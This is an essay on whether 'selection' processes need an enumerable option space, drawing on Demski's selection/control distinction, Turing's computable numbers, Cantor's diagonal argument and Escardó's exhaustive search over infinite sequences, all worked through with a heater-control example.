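# Selectors, Controllers and Continuous Options: Does Optimization Require an Enumerable Space?

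## Selectors, controllers and the argument from enumeration

In research on artificial intelligence and agency, optimization broadly means bringing about outcomes that rank high by some standard and that chance would rarely produce. A program that scores ten thousand wing designs and prints the best one does this. So does an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level in rough air, although it never compares flights and only corrects the one in progress. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that the word "optimizer" covers two quite different kinds of process. In Demski's terms, the design program is a selection process, or selector, and the autopilot is a control process, or controller.

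Demski mentions, among other features of a selector, that its options can be enumerated, which in everyday English means that something could go through them one by one. Wing designs in a file fit that description, but voltages and angles seem not to, because they can take any value in a range, and between any two values there is always a third. A process for picking the best voltage looks like a selector, but if selectors need options that they can list, perhaps it is a controller.

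### A small target in a large space

The notion that Demski splits in two goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008). *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits relative to the space of possible outcomes. This requires a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes, and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. The target is the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and its size is the fraction of the whole space it fills. A process that lands in the best millionth of the space has hit a one-in-a-million target (Yudkowsky then takes a logarithm to express this in bits). If the number of outcomes is finite, counting them gives the fraction. Otherwise, Yudkowsky integrates over a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. As an example of a very small target, he notes that anyone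 shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The resulting number depends on the outcome, the preference ordering, the space and the way of sizing sets within it, but not on how the process reached the outcome. A process that tried a million options gets the same number as one that reached the same result by a formula. Yudkowsky's more recent wording is less neutral about method. In his reference entry *Optimization*, last edited in May 2026, he describes an optimization process as getting the world into improbable states "by searching for actions and plans". His main example is chess, where a spectator who cannot predict the next move of Magnus Carlsen, or of the chess program Stockfish, can still predict with some confidence who will win. The opposite is true of a ball rolling down a rugged mountain. Following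 the local slope step by step predicts where the ball gets stuck, while assuming that it is taking the fastest route to the valley floor predicts badly. So Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball, even though both are physical systems that obey their own rules at every step.

### The definition that prompted the distinction

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) went further and defined an optimizer entirely by its internal workings. They worried that training might produce a model that itself runs an optimization process, a "mesa-optimizer", and that this model might pursue an objective other than the one its training rewarded. To study when that happens, they first needed a test for whether a system is an optimizer.

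Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for the elements "that score high according to some objective function", and if it contains an explicit representation of that function. The elements can be possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible settings of a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and planning algorithms because they search through plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap. Hubinger and colleagues say that ordinary image classifiers, though training has optimized them for accuracy, generally do no optimizing themselves.

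Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. Two systems could produce the same outputs from the same inputs even though only one is an optimizer.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* objects that this definition includes selection but excludes control, a choice that "isn't obviously right". Excluding bottle caps is no problem, because they have no meaningful sensors or actuators. But a thermostat has both, and corrects the temperature whenever its readings are off. Plants are something like very complicated thermostats. No part of a plant seems to represent a target explicitly, yet plants achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings. A guided missile may even carry a simple model of the world, but if it plans by explicit formulae, as Demski tentatively guesses, it too lacks a goal in the 2019 sense. The definition groups thermostats, plants and such missiles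 with bottle caps, even though some of them are powerful.

### Two clusters

Demski's model case of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It starts from some option, such as a particular combination of neural-network weights, then repeatedly constructs altered versions and gets feedback on how good each one is. It sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck too early, and after many rounds it outputs a single choice. The most basic selector is a filter, which lets some things through and rejects the rest in one pass. Natural selection repeats the filtering over many generations and so achieves much more.

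The standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into movements of its actuators. It flies only once, so it cannot try one path, observe the result and start again. If the missile hits a small target, the target is small compared with all the paths the missile could have taken but did not, and someone has to work out what those paths were.

Four differences separate the two cases, and Demski tries several of them out as possible definitions. None survives as one.

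Demski's description of a selector begins with direct access. A selector "can directly instantiate any element of the search space", though it usually has no time to instantiate all of them. The missile, by contrast, can reach a place only by passing through the places in between. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay whose title reverses Demski's, illustrates direct access with a device that lets its owner find the target by teleporting to any point in space and back. Some search algorithms seem to lack direct access because they consider only small changes to the last option they looked at. Demski still counts them as selectors, because every option remains available and the algorithm considers a shorter list only to make the search efficient.

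A selector also gets feedback on each option it constructs, whereas the missile gets full feedback on only one flight, too late to use it. Defining selection by this feedback has some appeal because it gives a sliding scale. If evaluating an option takes almost no effort, a process can check every option and output the best. As evaluation takes more effort, the process has to choose more carefully what to evaluate, and when the effort required becomes infinite, it can only output one option and try to make it a good one. Demski agrees that only control is left at that point. But the definition fits some cases badly. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts the weights using a small sample of data at a time, so its feedback is imperfect. A chess program cannot evaluate a move exactly and relies on estimates. Demski nevertheless regards both as "solidly"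 on the selection side. And a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

Selectors and controllers also differ in whether one choice affects the next. When a selector evaluates an option, the other options stay as good as they were. In a game or in flight, an early choice can change the value of later ones or remove them. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever does nothing to the other machines, and each machine is as good on the hundredth pull as on the first, apart from random noise. By this test the gambler should be a selector, but Demski classes the problem as control because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, including those made as experiments.

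The remaining difference is whether only the final output counts. Gradient descent can produce useless networks for a million steps as long as the last one works. If the same training ran live on a website, the earlier networks would matter too, because each visitor would get whatever the network produced at that moment. Computer scientists call these offline and online algorithms. Demski considers this distinction the best of the proposed definitions but still feels that it misses something. Evolution is the counterexample, because Demski considers it obviously a selection process even though it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

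Enumeration comes up only after all this, in a passage about what goes on inside the two kinds of process. Demski writes that if we know something is a selection process, we know a good deal about its interior: "there is a space of options, which can be enumerated", the process is trying them, and there is some kind of evaluation. We learn nothing similar from knowing that something is a control process, because a controller can have anything inside it and what matters is how effective it is.

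A chess program can be both a selector and a controller. It is a controller in the match, where it has to play well and every move counts. To choose each move, it acts as a selector, scoring a great many possible moves. Demski notes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers, and ends up suggesting that "selection" and "control" may be two ways of analysing a process more than two kinds of thing.

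Demski says that the post contains no precise formal statement of the distinction. It describes two clusters of features that tend to go together and gives examples. Later writers have not always kept the same features. In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Rubi Hudson (2024) describes selectors as processes that can construct and evaluate arbitrary elements of the search space and then choose the best, and does not mention enumeration. Hudson gives the thermostat as a standard example of a controller and adds that the line between the two is not always clear.

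### A heater and four devices

A small example makes the question about continuous options easier to handle. Suppose that an electric heater warms a room, and that its control knob sets the voltage to any fraction u of the maximum, from 0 to 1. The heat from a simple electric element grows with the square of the voltage. Suppose that the room, once it has settled, reaches a temperature of

T(u) = 10 + 22u² degrees.

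With the heater off, the room is at 10 degrees, and at full voltage it reaches 32. Reaching the target of 21 requires 22u² = 11, so the best setting is u = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Settings from roughly 0.691 to 0.723, about 3 percent of the knob's range, bring the room to within half a degree of the target.

Here are four devices that could work the knob.

The simulator stores the formula for T(u). It computes the temperature for 101 settings (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), compares each result with the target of 21 degrees, and sends the best setting to the heater. That setting is 0.71, which gives 21.09 degrees. With steps of 0.001, the best setting would be 0.707, and the room would end up within 0.004 degrees of the target. The heater stays off during the calculation, so the other settings are never tried on the room itself.

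The solver uses the same formula backwards. It computes u = √((21 − 10)/22) and sends the result to the heater. It never calculates how warm the room would be at a trial setting, so it has nothing to compare.

The adjuster uses a thermometer and a rule instead of a formula. It waits for the room temperature to settle, then raises u by 0.01 for every degree the room is too cold, or lowers it by 0.01 for every degree too warm. Starting from u = 0.5, it measures 15.5 degrees, which is 5.5 too cold, and raises u to 0.555. The room warms to 16.8 degrees, so the adjuster raises u to about 0.597, which brings the room to 17.8 degrees. The setting continues towards 0.7071 in shrinking steps, and everyone in the room feels each temperature along the way.

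The switch is cruder. It turns the heater fully on when the temperature falls below 20.5 degrees and fully off when it rises above 21.5. The room drifts towards 32 degrees with the heater on and towards 10 with it off, so the temperature keeps rising and falling around 21. Because 21 is halfway between 10 and 32, the heater is on about half the time. The switch uses only the settings 0 and 1, never one near 0.7071.

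By Demski's list of features, the simulator belongs with simulated annealing. It can construct any setting to within the accuracy of its arithmetic, it gets a score for each setting it constructs, scoring one setting doesn't change the others, and only the setting it finally sends to the heater affects the room. The adjuster and the switch belong with the missile because each acts on the one real room and corrects for the effects of its earlier actions. The solver is harder to place because only its final output affects the room, as with the simulator, but it doesn't try out any settings. Demski remarks that planning by formula would not make missiles selectors, which suggests that the solver is not a selector either. But the solver is not much like a missile, since it doesn't read a thermometer and acts only once.

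### The enumeration argument

The simulator looks like a clear case of selection, but the enumeration argument casts doubt on cases like it. The argument has three premises.

1. A selector picks from options that it can enumerate.
2. Nothing can enumerate a continuous space.
3. Whatever reaches a good option without enumerating the options steers towards it, as a controller does.

Therefore a selector over a continuous space is really a controller.

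The first premise takes Demski's clause about a space of options and treats it as a condition that every selector has to meet.

The second rests on a fact about continuous ranges that the heater's knob illustrates. Between any two settings there is always another. For example, 0.705 lies between 0.70 and 0.71, 0.7025 lies between 0.70 and 0.705, and so on without end. The settings therefore can't be gone through in order of size, because no setting comes next after 0. No other order works either, since Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list, even an infinitely long one, contains every number from 0 to 1.

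The third premise draws on more than one idea in the post. If a process has not gone through all its options, it cannot have found a good one by comparing them all. It must have been guided there in some other way, as a missile is. In discussing the sliding scale of costs, Demski describes a process that cannot feasibly evaluate its options but might still have some information about the objective, perhaps the objective's source code. This information has to serve as its sensors and actuators. The solver fits this description rather well, with the formula for T(u) in place of a thermometer. Demski also grants that an efficient search algorithm acts partly as a controller, because each evaluation uses computing time that it cannot recover, and it has to decide where to look next based on what it has found so far. The premise generalizes from these cases to everything that finds a good option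 without a complete list.

In the heater example, the argument applies to the simulator as well as the solver. The simulator examined 101 settings and skipped all those in between, including the best one, 1/√2. The decimal expansion of 1/√2 never ends, so no grid of hundredths, thousandths or finer decimal steps contains it. If the simulator did not enumerate its options, then by the third premise it steered, and it belongs with the adjuster. Neural network training would also count as control, because the mathematics of training treats a network's weights as numbers that vary continuously. Yet a combination of such weights was Demski's own example of an option that a selector constructs. Selection would cover only chess moves, the designs in the file and other discrete options. If Demski is right that the 2019 definition covers only selectors, it would then exclude learning algorithms, which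 Hubinger and colleagues name as their first example of optimizers.

Nobody appears to have published this argument. It is a reconstruction from the wording of one clause in a post by Demski, who neither states the premises nor draws the conclusion. The clause is in an informal list that ends with "etc.", near the end of the post, and in the last paragraph Demski is "still somewhat confused" about the whole issue.

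## What it means for a space to be enumerable

The second premise of the enumeration argument, that nothing can enumerate a continuous space, is true or false depending on what "enumerate" means. Alan Turing used the word in two senses in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The computable numbers are the real numbers that some program can approximate to any requested accuracy. Turing called them "enumerable", and later in the paper he proved that no machine can enumerate them "by finite means". Both statements are correct. The first means that the computable numbers can be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers, and the second means that no program can print the list.

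At least five properties could pass for enumerability.

- A set is countable if its members can pair off with the whole numbers or with some of them. The pairing only has to exist, and no program needs to be able to carry it out.
- A set is computably enumerable if some program prints every member sooner or later and never prints anything else. For a number whose digits never end, the program prints a finite description, such as a formula or another program.
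- A set contains a computably enumerable dense set if a program can list some of its members that come arbitrarily close to all the others.
- A set is finite at a fixed precision if only finitely many options remain once differences below a certain size stop counting.
- A set is open to request if a process can build and score any member that someone describes to it. Nobody has to go through the members in any order.

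The properties come apart even on familiar sets of numbers.

| | Whole numbers | Fractions from 0 to 1 | Computable numbers from 0 to 1 | All real numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Computably enumerable | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contains a computably enumerable dense set | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite at a fixed precision | no | yes | yes | yes |
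| Open to request | yes | yes | yes | yes, if a description can be an endless series of approximations |

### Listing the fractions

Whole numbers are easy to list, because each has a next one. A fraction has none, so a program that tried to print the fractions in order of size could not get past 0. But it can print them in order of denominator instead:

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, 1/6, 5/6, …

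The program leaves out 2/4 and other fractions that have already appeared in simpler form. Every fraction from 0 to 1 has a denominator, and only finitely many fractions come before it in the list, so the program reaches each one in a finite time. If the heater's knob accepted only fractions, there would still be no next setting after 0, but a program could list all the settings. The lack of a next setting therefore doesn't explain why a continuous range is hard to enumerate.

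A bounded continuous range does better than the whole numbers on one of the five properties. If differences below a thousandth don't matter, 1,001 evenly spaced settings can stand in for the whole range from 0 to 1. The whole numbers have no such finite substitute, because there are infinitely many of them, each a full unit from the next.

### Cantor's diagonal argument

The real numbers from 0 to 1, by contrast, cannot all appear on any list, however it is produced. Given any infinite list of them, written as decimals, we can build a number that is not on it, digit by digit. Its first digit is 6 if the first number on the list has a 5 in first place, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on. If the list begins 0.1415…, 0.7500…, 0.3353…, the new number begins 0.566. It differs from the first number in the first place, from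 the second in the second place, and from every other number on the list somewhere. Using only fives and sixes avoids a complication with numbers that have two decimal forms, such as 0.5000…, which can also be written 0.4999…. If the new number is added to the list, the same construction produces another that is missing.

In ordinary mathematics, the real numbers cannot be enumerated. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, constructed a mathematical universe in which the real numbers are countable, but neither the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) nor the axiom of countable choice holds there.

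Cantor's result has less to do with selectors than it may seem. A program is a finite text, and finite texts are countable, because they can be listed from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length. So there are far more real numbers than programs, and most real numbers have no program that approximates them. The range is uncountable only because it includes these numbers. Turing defined one of them in words, but no digital selector could compute one as its answer. A fairer test of the second premise would consider only the computable numbers.

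### The computable numbers

Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the idea of a computable number to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if, for any whole number n, we can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. Turing's machines gave "we can obtain" an exact meaning. All fractions are computable, and so are π, e and every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, including the heater's best setting, 1/√2.

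Turing showed that the computable numbers are countable by representing the machines that compute them as whole numbers. He wrote each machine's table of instructions in a standard form with only seven symbols, then replaced the symbols with the digits 1 to 7. For example, a four-instruction machine that prints 010101… forever becomes a 47-digit number. Several machines may compute the same number, but no whole number stands for more than one machine, so there are at most as many computable numbers as whole numbers.

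No program can list all the computable numbers. If one did, another program could use the list to approximate each entry and so compute a number that the list lacks.

The diagonal construction is awkward here because approximations to a number don't always determine its digits. Avigad and Brattka give the example of a number whose approximations begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. Its first binary digit is still unknown, because a later approximation may be slightly above or below 1/2. Another of Cantor's proofs avoids digits by using smaller and smaller intervals to close in on the missing number. Bauer and Hanson's version goes as follows.

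1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Call the current interval's left end x and its width w. Approximate the next entry on the list with an error of less than w/10.
3. If the approximation is at or above the interval's midpoint, the entry itself must lie above x + 2w/5. Keep only the first fifth of the interval, from x to x + w/5.
4. If the approximation is below the midpoint, the entry must lie below x + 3w/5. Keep only the last fifth, from x + 4w/5 to x + w.
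5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller interval and the next entry.

Either way, the entry is outside the part that is kept. After n rounds the interval is 1/5ⁿ wide, and exactly one number lies inside all the intervals. That number is not on the list, because round k excludes aₖ for every k. It is also computable, since running n rounds gives it to within 1/5ⁿ. So the supposed program did not list every computable number.

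For the list of fractions above, the step for 0 leaves the interval from 0.8 to 1, the step for 1 leaves 0.8 to 0.84, and the step for 1/2 leaves 0.832 to 0.84. Continuing this way gives a computable number just under 0.84 that is not a fraction.

Because the two cases overlap, a rough approximation of each entry is always enough to choose between them. If an entry lies between 2/5 and 3/5 of the way along, either answer is safe. If the rule instead asked whether each entry lies above or below the exact midpoint, no approximation, however accurate, could settle the question for an entry equal to the midpoint.

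### Why a list of all programs does not help

One could object that a program can list all programs in order of length, and every computable number has a program on that list, so the list of programs might serve as a list of numbers.

But many programs don't compute a number. Some print a few digits and then run forever without printing another. Turing called such machines circular, and those that never stop printing digits circle-free. If the interval procedure tries to get an approximation from a circular program, it may run forever. A time limit doesn't solve this, because a slow program looks the same as one that will never print another digit, so any limit excludes some circle-free programs.

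Turing proved that no test can tell circle-free machines from circular ones, so we cannot use one to remove the circular machines from the list. If such a test existed, we could build a machine H that goes through the whole numbers in turn and tests whether each describes a circle-free machine. Whenever H finds one, it writes one more digit: the first digit of the first circle-free machine's output, the second digit of the second one's, and so on. Since the test always finishes and circle-free machines always produce their digits, H should write digits forever, which would make H itself circle-free.

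But H eventually reaches the number that describes H itself. If H is, say, the thousandth circle-free machine it has found, it must write the thousandth digit of its own output. To find that digit, it must run its own instructions up to the thousandth digit, which again requires finding the thousandth digit of its own output. H never writes another digit, which makes it circular. The test would have to classify H as both circle-free and circular, so it cannot exist. Turing knew of a shorter proof, based directly on a diagonal number that differs from every computable one, but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

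A program can still list a large part of the computable numbers. For example, the square roots of the fractions from 0 to 1 are as easy to list as the fractions themselves, and they include 1/√2, the square root of 1/2. If the target temperature is any fraction t between 10 and 32 degrees, the heater's best setting is √((t − 10)/22), which is also on this list. A selector for one problem does not need a list that would work for every problem.

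### What a dense list gives

A list can be useful even if it omits the best option. For example, a list of all fractions omits 1/√2. If a fraction p/q equaled 1/√2, then q² would equal 2p², which is impossible because 2 divides a square an even number of times but divides twice a square an odd number of times. The list still contains fractions as close to 1/√2 as anyone likes.

Mathematicians routinely compute on continuous spaces in this way. Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Computable Operations on Compact Subsets of Metric Spaces*, describe the usual method, which is to fix a list of points that is dense in the space and to approximate every other point by points on the list. For the numbers from 0 to 1 they use fractions whose denominators are powers of two:

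0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, …

Every number in the range is within 1/2ᵐ of at least one of the first 2ᵐ entries. Among the first 4 entries, the best heater setting is 3/4, which brings the room to about 22.4 degrees. Among the first 32 it is 23/32, which gives about 21.4 degrees, and among the first 256 it is 181/256, which gives 20.998. Park and colleagues also build lists of this kind for spaces whose members are shapes or functions, so a continuously varying wing outline is in principle no harder to handle than a voltage.

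A setting close to the best one gives a temperature close to the target only because temperature varies continuously with the setting. For two settings u and v, the temperatures differ by 22 × |u² − v²| = 22 × (u + v) × |u − v|. Since u + v is at most 2, the difference is at most 44 × |u − v|. A fraction within ε/44 of the best setting therefore brings the room to within ε degrees of the target. For a thousandth of a degree, a fraction within 1/44,000 of the best setting is enough, and one of the first 65,536 entries on the list is that close.

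If the score is not continuous, a dense list cannot always replace a complete one. Suppose the score is 1 if u is exactly 1/√2 and 0 for every other setting. Every fraction then scores 0. A program could go through the list of fractions forever and find no sign of a better setting, even though the fractions come arbitrarily close to it.

This counts less against digital selectors than it first appears to, because no program that receives settings as approximations can compute this score. However close to 1/√2 the approximations place u, the true setting could still be slightly different, which would make the score 0, so the program can never safely output 1. More generally, as Avigad and Brattka describe, any function on the real numbers that is computable in the modern sense must be continuous. If a continuous score has a high point, it is nearly as high throughout some region around that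 point. The region may be extremely narrow, but it contains fractions, and the list eventually reaches one of them.

The isolated score is computable if the settings are given as formulas instead. A program that receives "the square root of p/q" can check whether p/q equals 1/2 and return 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. But those formulas can also be listed, and the list includes the setting that scores 1.

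### Finite precision

Digital hardware never operates on a continuum. Turing argued that a person computing on paper can use only finitely many symbols, because an infinite supply would include symbols that differed "to an arbitrarily small extent" and nobody could reliably tell them apart. For the same reason, a digital circuit distinguishes a limited number of voltage levels, usually two, and combines them into codes.

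Suppose the heater has a 16-bit knob with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 codes, and code k sets u to k/65,536. The simulator could try every setting in a fraction of a second. The best is code 46,341, which brings the room to within 0.00003 degrees of the target. The option space on this hardware is finite, so the second premise is false here.

As finite spaces grow, they soon become impossible to list in practice. A 64-by-64 block of neural network weights, stored as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, has 2^65,536 possible states. That number has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The space is enumerable in the literal sense, because a short program could print every combination in order if it ran for long enough, but no computer will ever get through more than a negligible part of it.

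Literal enumerability therefore doesn't distinguish selectors from controllers among digital systems, because they all have it. If the adjuster runs on a chip, it stores its settings as codes, as the simulator does, so it has a finite list of settings to choose from. A digitally controlled missile likewise has a finite list of fin angles.

Defining "enumerable" as short enough to list in practice puts the line between selectors and controllers in the wrong place. The switch is a controller, yet its two settings, on and off, are easy to list. Demski regards neural network training as solidly on the selection side, although its space is too large to list.

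### Access on request

The simulator can score any setting it receives. Given 0.7, 181/256, or the square root of 1/2, it can calculate the temperature without needing a list of the settings it might receive.

A request for a whole number or a fraction is the number written out. A request for a computable number can be a program that approximates it. This carries a small risk, because Turing showed that nobody can check every such program in advance, and a faulty one would leave the simulator waiting. But a faulty program doesn't describe a setting, so it doesn't make any option unavailable.

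For arbitrary real numbers, the answer depends on what counts as a description. In 1936 Turing declined to define computable functions for all real numbers because "there is no general method of describing a real number". If a description must be finite, he was right, and most settings between 0 and 1 cannot be requested. The modern definition, which Park and colleagues also use, allows an input to be an endless series of increasingly accurate approximations from any source. A function is computable if a program can turn any such series into approximations of the result. Measuring the position of an analog dial more and more finely could provide such a series. On this definition, every real setting can be requested, because the simulator never needs the whole series. A reading of u accurate to 0.0002 is enough to fix the temperature to within 0.009 degrees.

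The second premise is true if "enumerate" means listing every real number in a range, with or without a program. For the computable numbers, it is true if a program has to print the list, but false if the list only has to exist. It is also false if a dense list is enough, if the hardware works at a fixed precision, or if the options only need to be available on request.

Demski's own account of a selector comes closest to the last of these. *Selection vs Control* describes selectors as having direct access to any element, which requires only that a process can produce any one option on request, not that it can go through them all. The same post also describes selection as a choice between "explicitly given possibilities", which sounds more like a list, but a rule can make possibilities explicit without listing them, as "any number from 0 to 1" does for the heater's settings. Demski's own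 example of an element is a combination of neural-network weights, and people specify the space of those combinations by the number of weights, never by writing them all out.

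## Searching a continuous space completely

Listing a set and searching it completely are different tasks, and for some sets a program can do one but not the other. The enumeration argument depends on the assumption that a complete comparison needs a complete list. This assumption is plausible because even a selector that can score any option can score only finitely many of them. If there are infinitely many options, it seems unable to rule out that it skipped a better one.

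In *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation*, the computer scientist Martín Escardó (2008) calls a set exhaustible if a single program can take any yes/no test that finishes on every member and determine, in finite time, whether all the members pass. Such a program can also determine whether at least one member passes, because it can use the opposite test to check whether they all fail. A set is searchable if a single program can also take any such test and produce a member that passes, whenever there is one. In both cases, the program can run the test any number of times but can't read the test's code.

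### Whole numbers

A program can search a finite set of whole numbers by trying each member, but no program can try every member of an infinite set.

To see why, suppose that a program could search all the whole numbers exhaustively. For any other program P, it could test each number n by checking whether P stops within n steps. Each test finishes, because n steps take a finite time. Some number passes if and only if P eventually stops, so the search would determine whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve, for reasons close to Turing's argument about circular machines. The same test works for the even numbers, the primes or any other infinite set of whole numbers, because such a set has members larger than any number of steps P might take.

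*Exact Real Search* (Ambridge, 2024) proves a logical version of this result with the proof assistant Agda. Searching the whole numbers would be equivalent to determining whether any given infinite sequence of 0s and 1s contains a 1 and, if so, where.

A program that works through a list of the whole numbers will find one that passes the test, if there is one. If there isn't, the program never stops and never has grounds for answering "none".

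Adding one more option, infinity, makes the search possible. Each number n becomes a sequence of n 0s followed by 1s forever, so 3 is 000111…, and infinity is 000…. Escardó gives a program that searches this larger set by building one special sequence and running the test on it. Counting from 0, digit i of the special sequence is 1 if any number from 0 to i passes the test, and 0 otherwise. The program works out each digit only when the test reads it. If some number passes, the special sequence stands for the smallest one that does, so it passes too. If the special sequence fails, no number passes, and neither does infinity.

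This doesn't solve the halting problem, because the test must now also finish when its input is infinity. Checking whether P stops within infinitely many steps may take forever, so that test is no longer permitted.

### Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s

Cantor space is the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. It is uncountable, by the same diagonal argument as the real numbers, yet a program can search all of it in finite time. Ulrich Berger found such a program in 1990, and it takes only a few lines of code. Escardó explained it in *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation.

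The program builds a sequence one digit at a time.

1. Find out whether any sequence that begins with 0 passes the test. If so, make the first digit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
2. Keep that digit fixed and choose the remaining digits in the same way.
3. Run the original test on the result. If the result fails, no sequence passes.

The first step is also a search. The program runs it by calling itself on the same test with the first digit fixed at 0. As before, it computes a digit only when a test reads it.

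Suppose that a sequence passes if its first two digits add up to 2. The program first considers sequences that begin with 0. These begin with 00 or 01, so their first two digits add up to 0 or 1, and they all fail. The first digit must therefore be 1. Sequences that begin with 10 also fail, so the second digit must be 1 too. The later digits don't affect the result, and the program fills them in with 0s if anything reads them. It runs the test on 11000…, which passes.

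If the test instead requires a sum of 3, the program never finds a passing sequence with a 0 in the next place, so it makes every digit 1. The result, 11111…, fails, and the program correctly reports that none of the uncountably many sequences passes.

### Why the search halts

The program can stop because any test that finishes on every sequence has a single limit on how many digits it reads in any sequence. This isn't obvious, since a test might read 10 digits of one sequence and 10 million of another.

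Suppose a test had no such limit. Then it would have no limit on either the sequences that begin with 0 or those that begin with 1, because if both halves had limits, the larger limit would hold for the whole set. We can divide a half with no limit by the second digit, choose a part that again has no limit, and continue in this way. The chosen digits form an infinite sequence. The test finishes on this sequence after reading, say, its first 50 digits. It then reads at most 50 digits of every other sequence that begins with the same 50, so the part containing those sequences has a limit, although we chose it because it had none.

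This proof relies on compactness. A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open regions covers it, finitely many of those regions are enough to cover it. A region is open if, for each of its points, it also contains everything close enough to that point. Each time the test finishes, its answer holds for the whole region of sequences that begin with the digits it read. These regions cover Cantor space, which is compact, so finitely many of them cover it. The whole numbers are not compact, because each number can be a region by itself, and no finite number of such regions covers an infinite set.

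Escardó proves that, under fairly general conditions, every exhaustible set is compact. The set of infinite sequences of whole numbers is neither countable nor exhaustible. A test may depend only on the first entry, so searching the set would require searching all the whole numbers.

If a test depends on at most the first n digits, fixing the first digit leaves a test that depends on at most the next n − 1. Once n digits are fixed, the remaining digits can't change the result, so the search can stop. The program doesn't need n in advance, because it computes a digit only when a test reads it. Breitner (2026), in *Seemingly impossible programs in Lean*, turned this reasoning into a proof checked by the proof checker Lean. The proof covers a version of the program whose tests come with a guarantee that such a limit exists. It shows that the search always halts, and that it finds a passing sequence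 if there is one.

The search can still take a long time to halt. The first twenty digits have about a million possible values, and each further digit doubles that number. On Escardó's laptop, the first program in the post took 1.7 seconds to determine that one function reads no further than the sixth digit, and 9.2 seconds for a similar function that stops at the seventh. The running time of later versions depends more on how many digits a test reads than on their positions in the sequence. Escardó (2007), in *Infinite sets that admit fast exhaustive search*, describes a program that took less than 3 seconds in total to decide, for each of two pairs of functions, whether the two functions agree on every infinite sequence. The functions read digits at positions as remote as 6⁸⁰, but comparing the first pair involved only 12 digits.

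### Yes/no tests on real numbers

Binary digits can describe any heater setting from 0 to 1, but a program can't search these settings in the same way because yes/no tests on real numbers are too limited. A test that receives a real number through approximations and finishes for every number from 0 to 1 must give the same answer for all of them.

Suppose instead that a test answers "no" for 0 and "yes" for 1. We run it on 1/2 and keep the half of the range whose ends get different answers. Repeating this narrows the range toward a single number c. The test answers for c after reading it to some finite accuracy, so all numbers close enough to c get the same answer as c. But the range eventually lies entirely among those numbers while its ends still get different answers, which is a contradiction.

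As Escardó points out, this makes the real numbers exhaustible in a trivial way. A program can run the test on 0 and stop, because every other number would get the same answer. But a heater needs tests whose answer depends on the setting, such as whether a setting brings the room to within half a degree of 21. No program can always decide this. If the setting leaves the room exactly half a degree too cold, even very accurate approximations can't rule out that the true temperature is slightly above or slightly below 20.5.

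Tests become possible again if they may either accept or reject borderline settings. Suppose a test reads the first ten binary digits of u, which narrow u to an interval of width 1/1,024. It computes the temperature at the middle of the interval and accepts if the result is within 0.1 degrees of 21. The temperature changes by at most 44 degrees per unit of u, so the computed temperature is off by at most about 0.02 degrees. The test therefore accepts every setting with a true error below 0.07 degrees and rejects every setting with a true error above 0.13.

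Settings in between may pass or fail. Some numbers also have two binary codes (1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), and a test of this kind may accept one and reject the other. Because it tests codes rather than numbers, it can give different answers across the range without contradicting the result about real numbers.

Berger's program can search these codes. For this test it fixes the first ten digits as 1011010001 and fills in the rest with 0s. This code gives a setting of about 0.7041, which brings the room to 20.91 degrees. Ambridge develops search and optimization on similar codes with the digits −1, 0 and 1, and requires each test to come with an explicit limit on how many digits it needs.

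### The grid method

With a tolerance, a much simpler search also works. It divides the knob's range into 220 equal intervals and computes the temperature at the middle of each. Every setting is within 1/440 of one of these midpoints, and 44/440 is 0.1, so its temperature is within 0.1 degrees of the temperature at that midpoint. This includes the best setting, 1/√2, so at least one midpoint must bring the room to within 0.1 degrees of the target, even if nobody knows where the best setting is. The best midpoint is about 0.7068, which gives 20.991 degrees.

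The same 220 calculations can show that no setting works. If the target were 35 degrees, the best midpoint would give 31.9, 3.1 too cold. No other setting could reduce the error by more than 0.1, so no setting in the continuous range comes within 2.9 degrees of the target.

More generally, suppose that a score changes by at most L per unit of u, and that the search should find an option that is near-optimal within ε, meaning that it scores no more than ε below the best possible. For a single setting between 0 and 1, it is enough to try

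N = L/(2ε) midpoints, rounded up.

For the heater, L = 44 and ε = 0.1, so the formula gives 220. The formula assumes that the range is bounded, L is a correct upper limit, and the computed scores are exact. If each score can be off by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2η.

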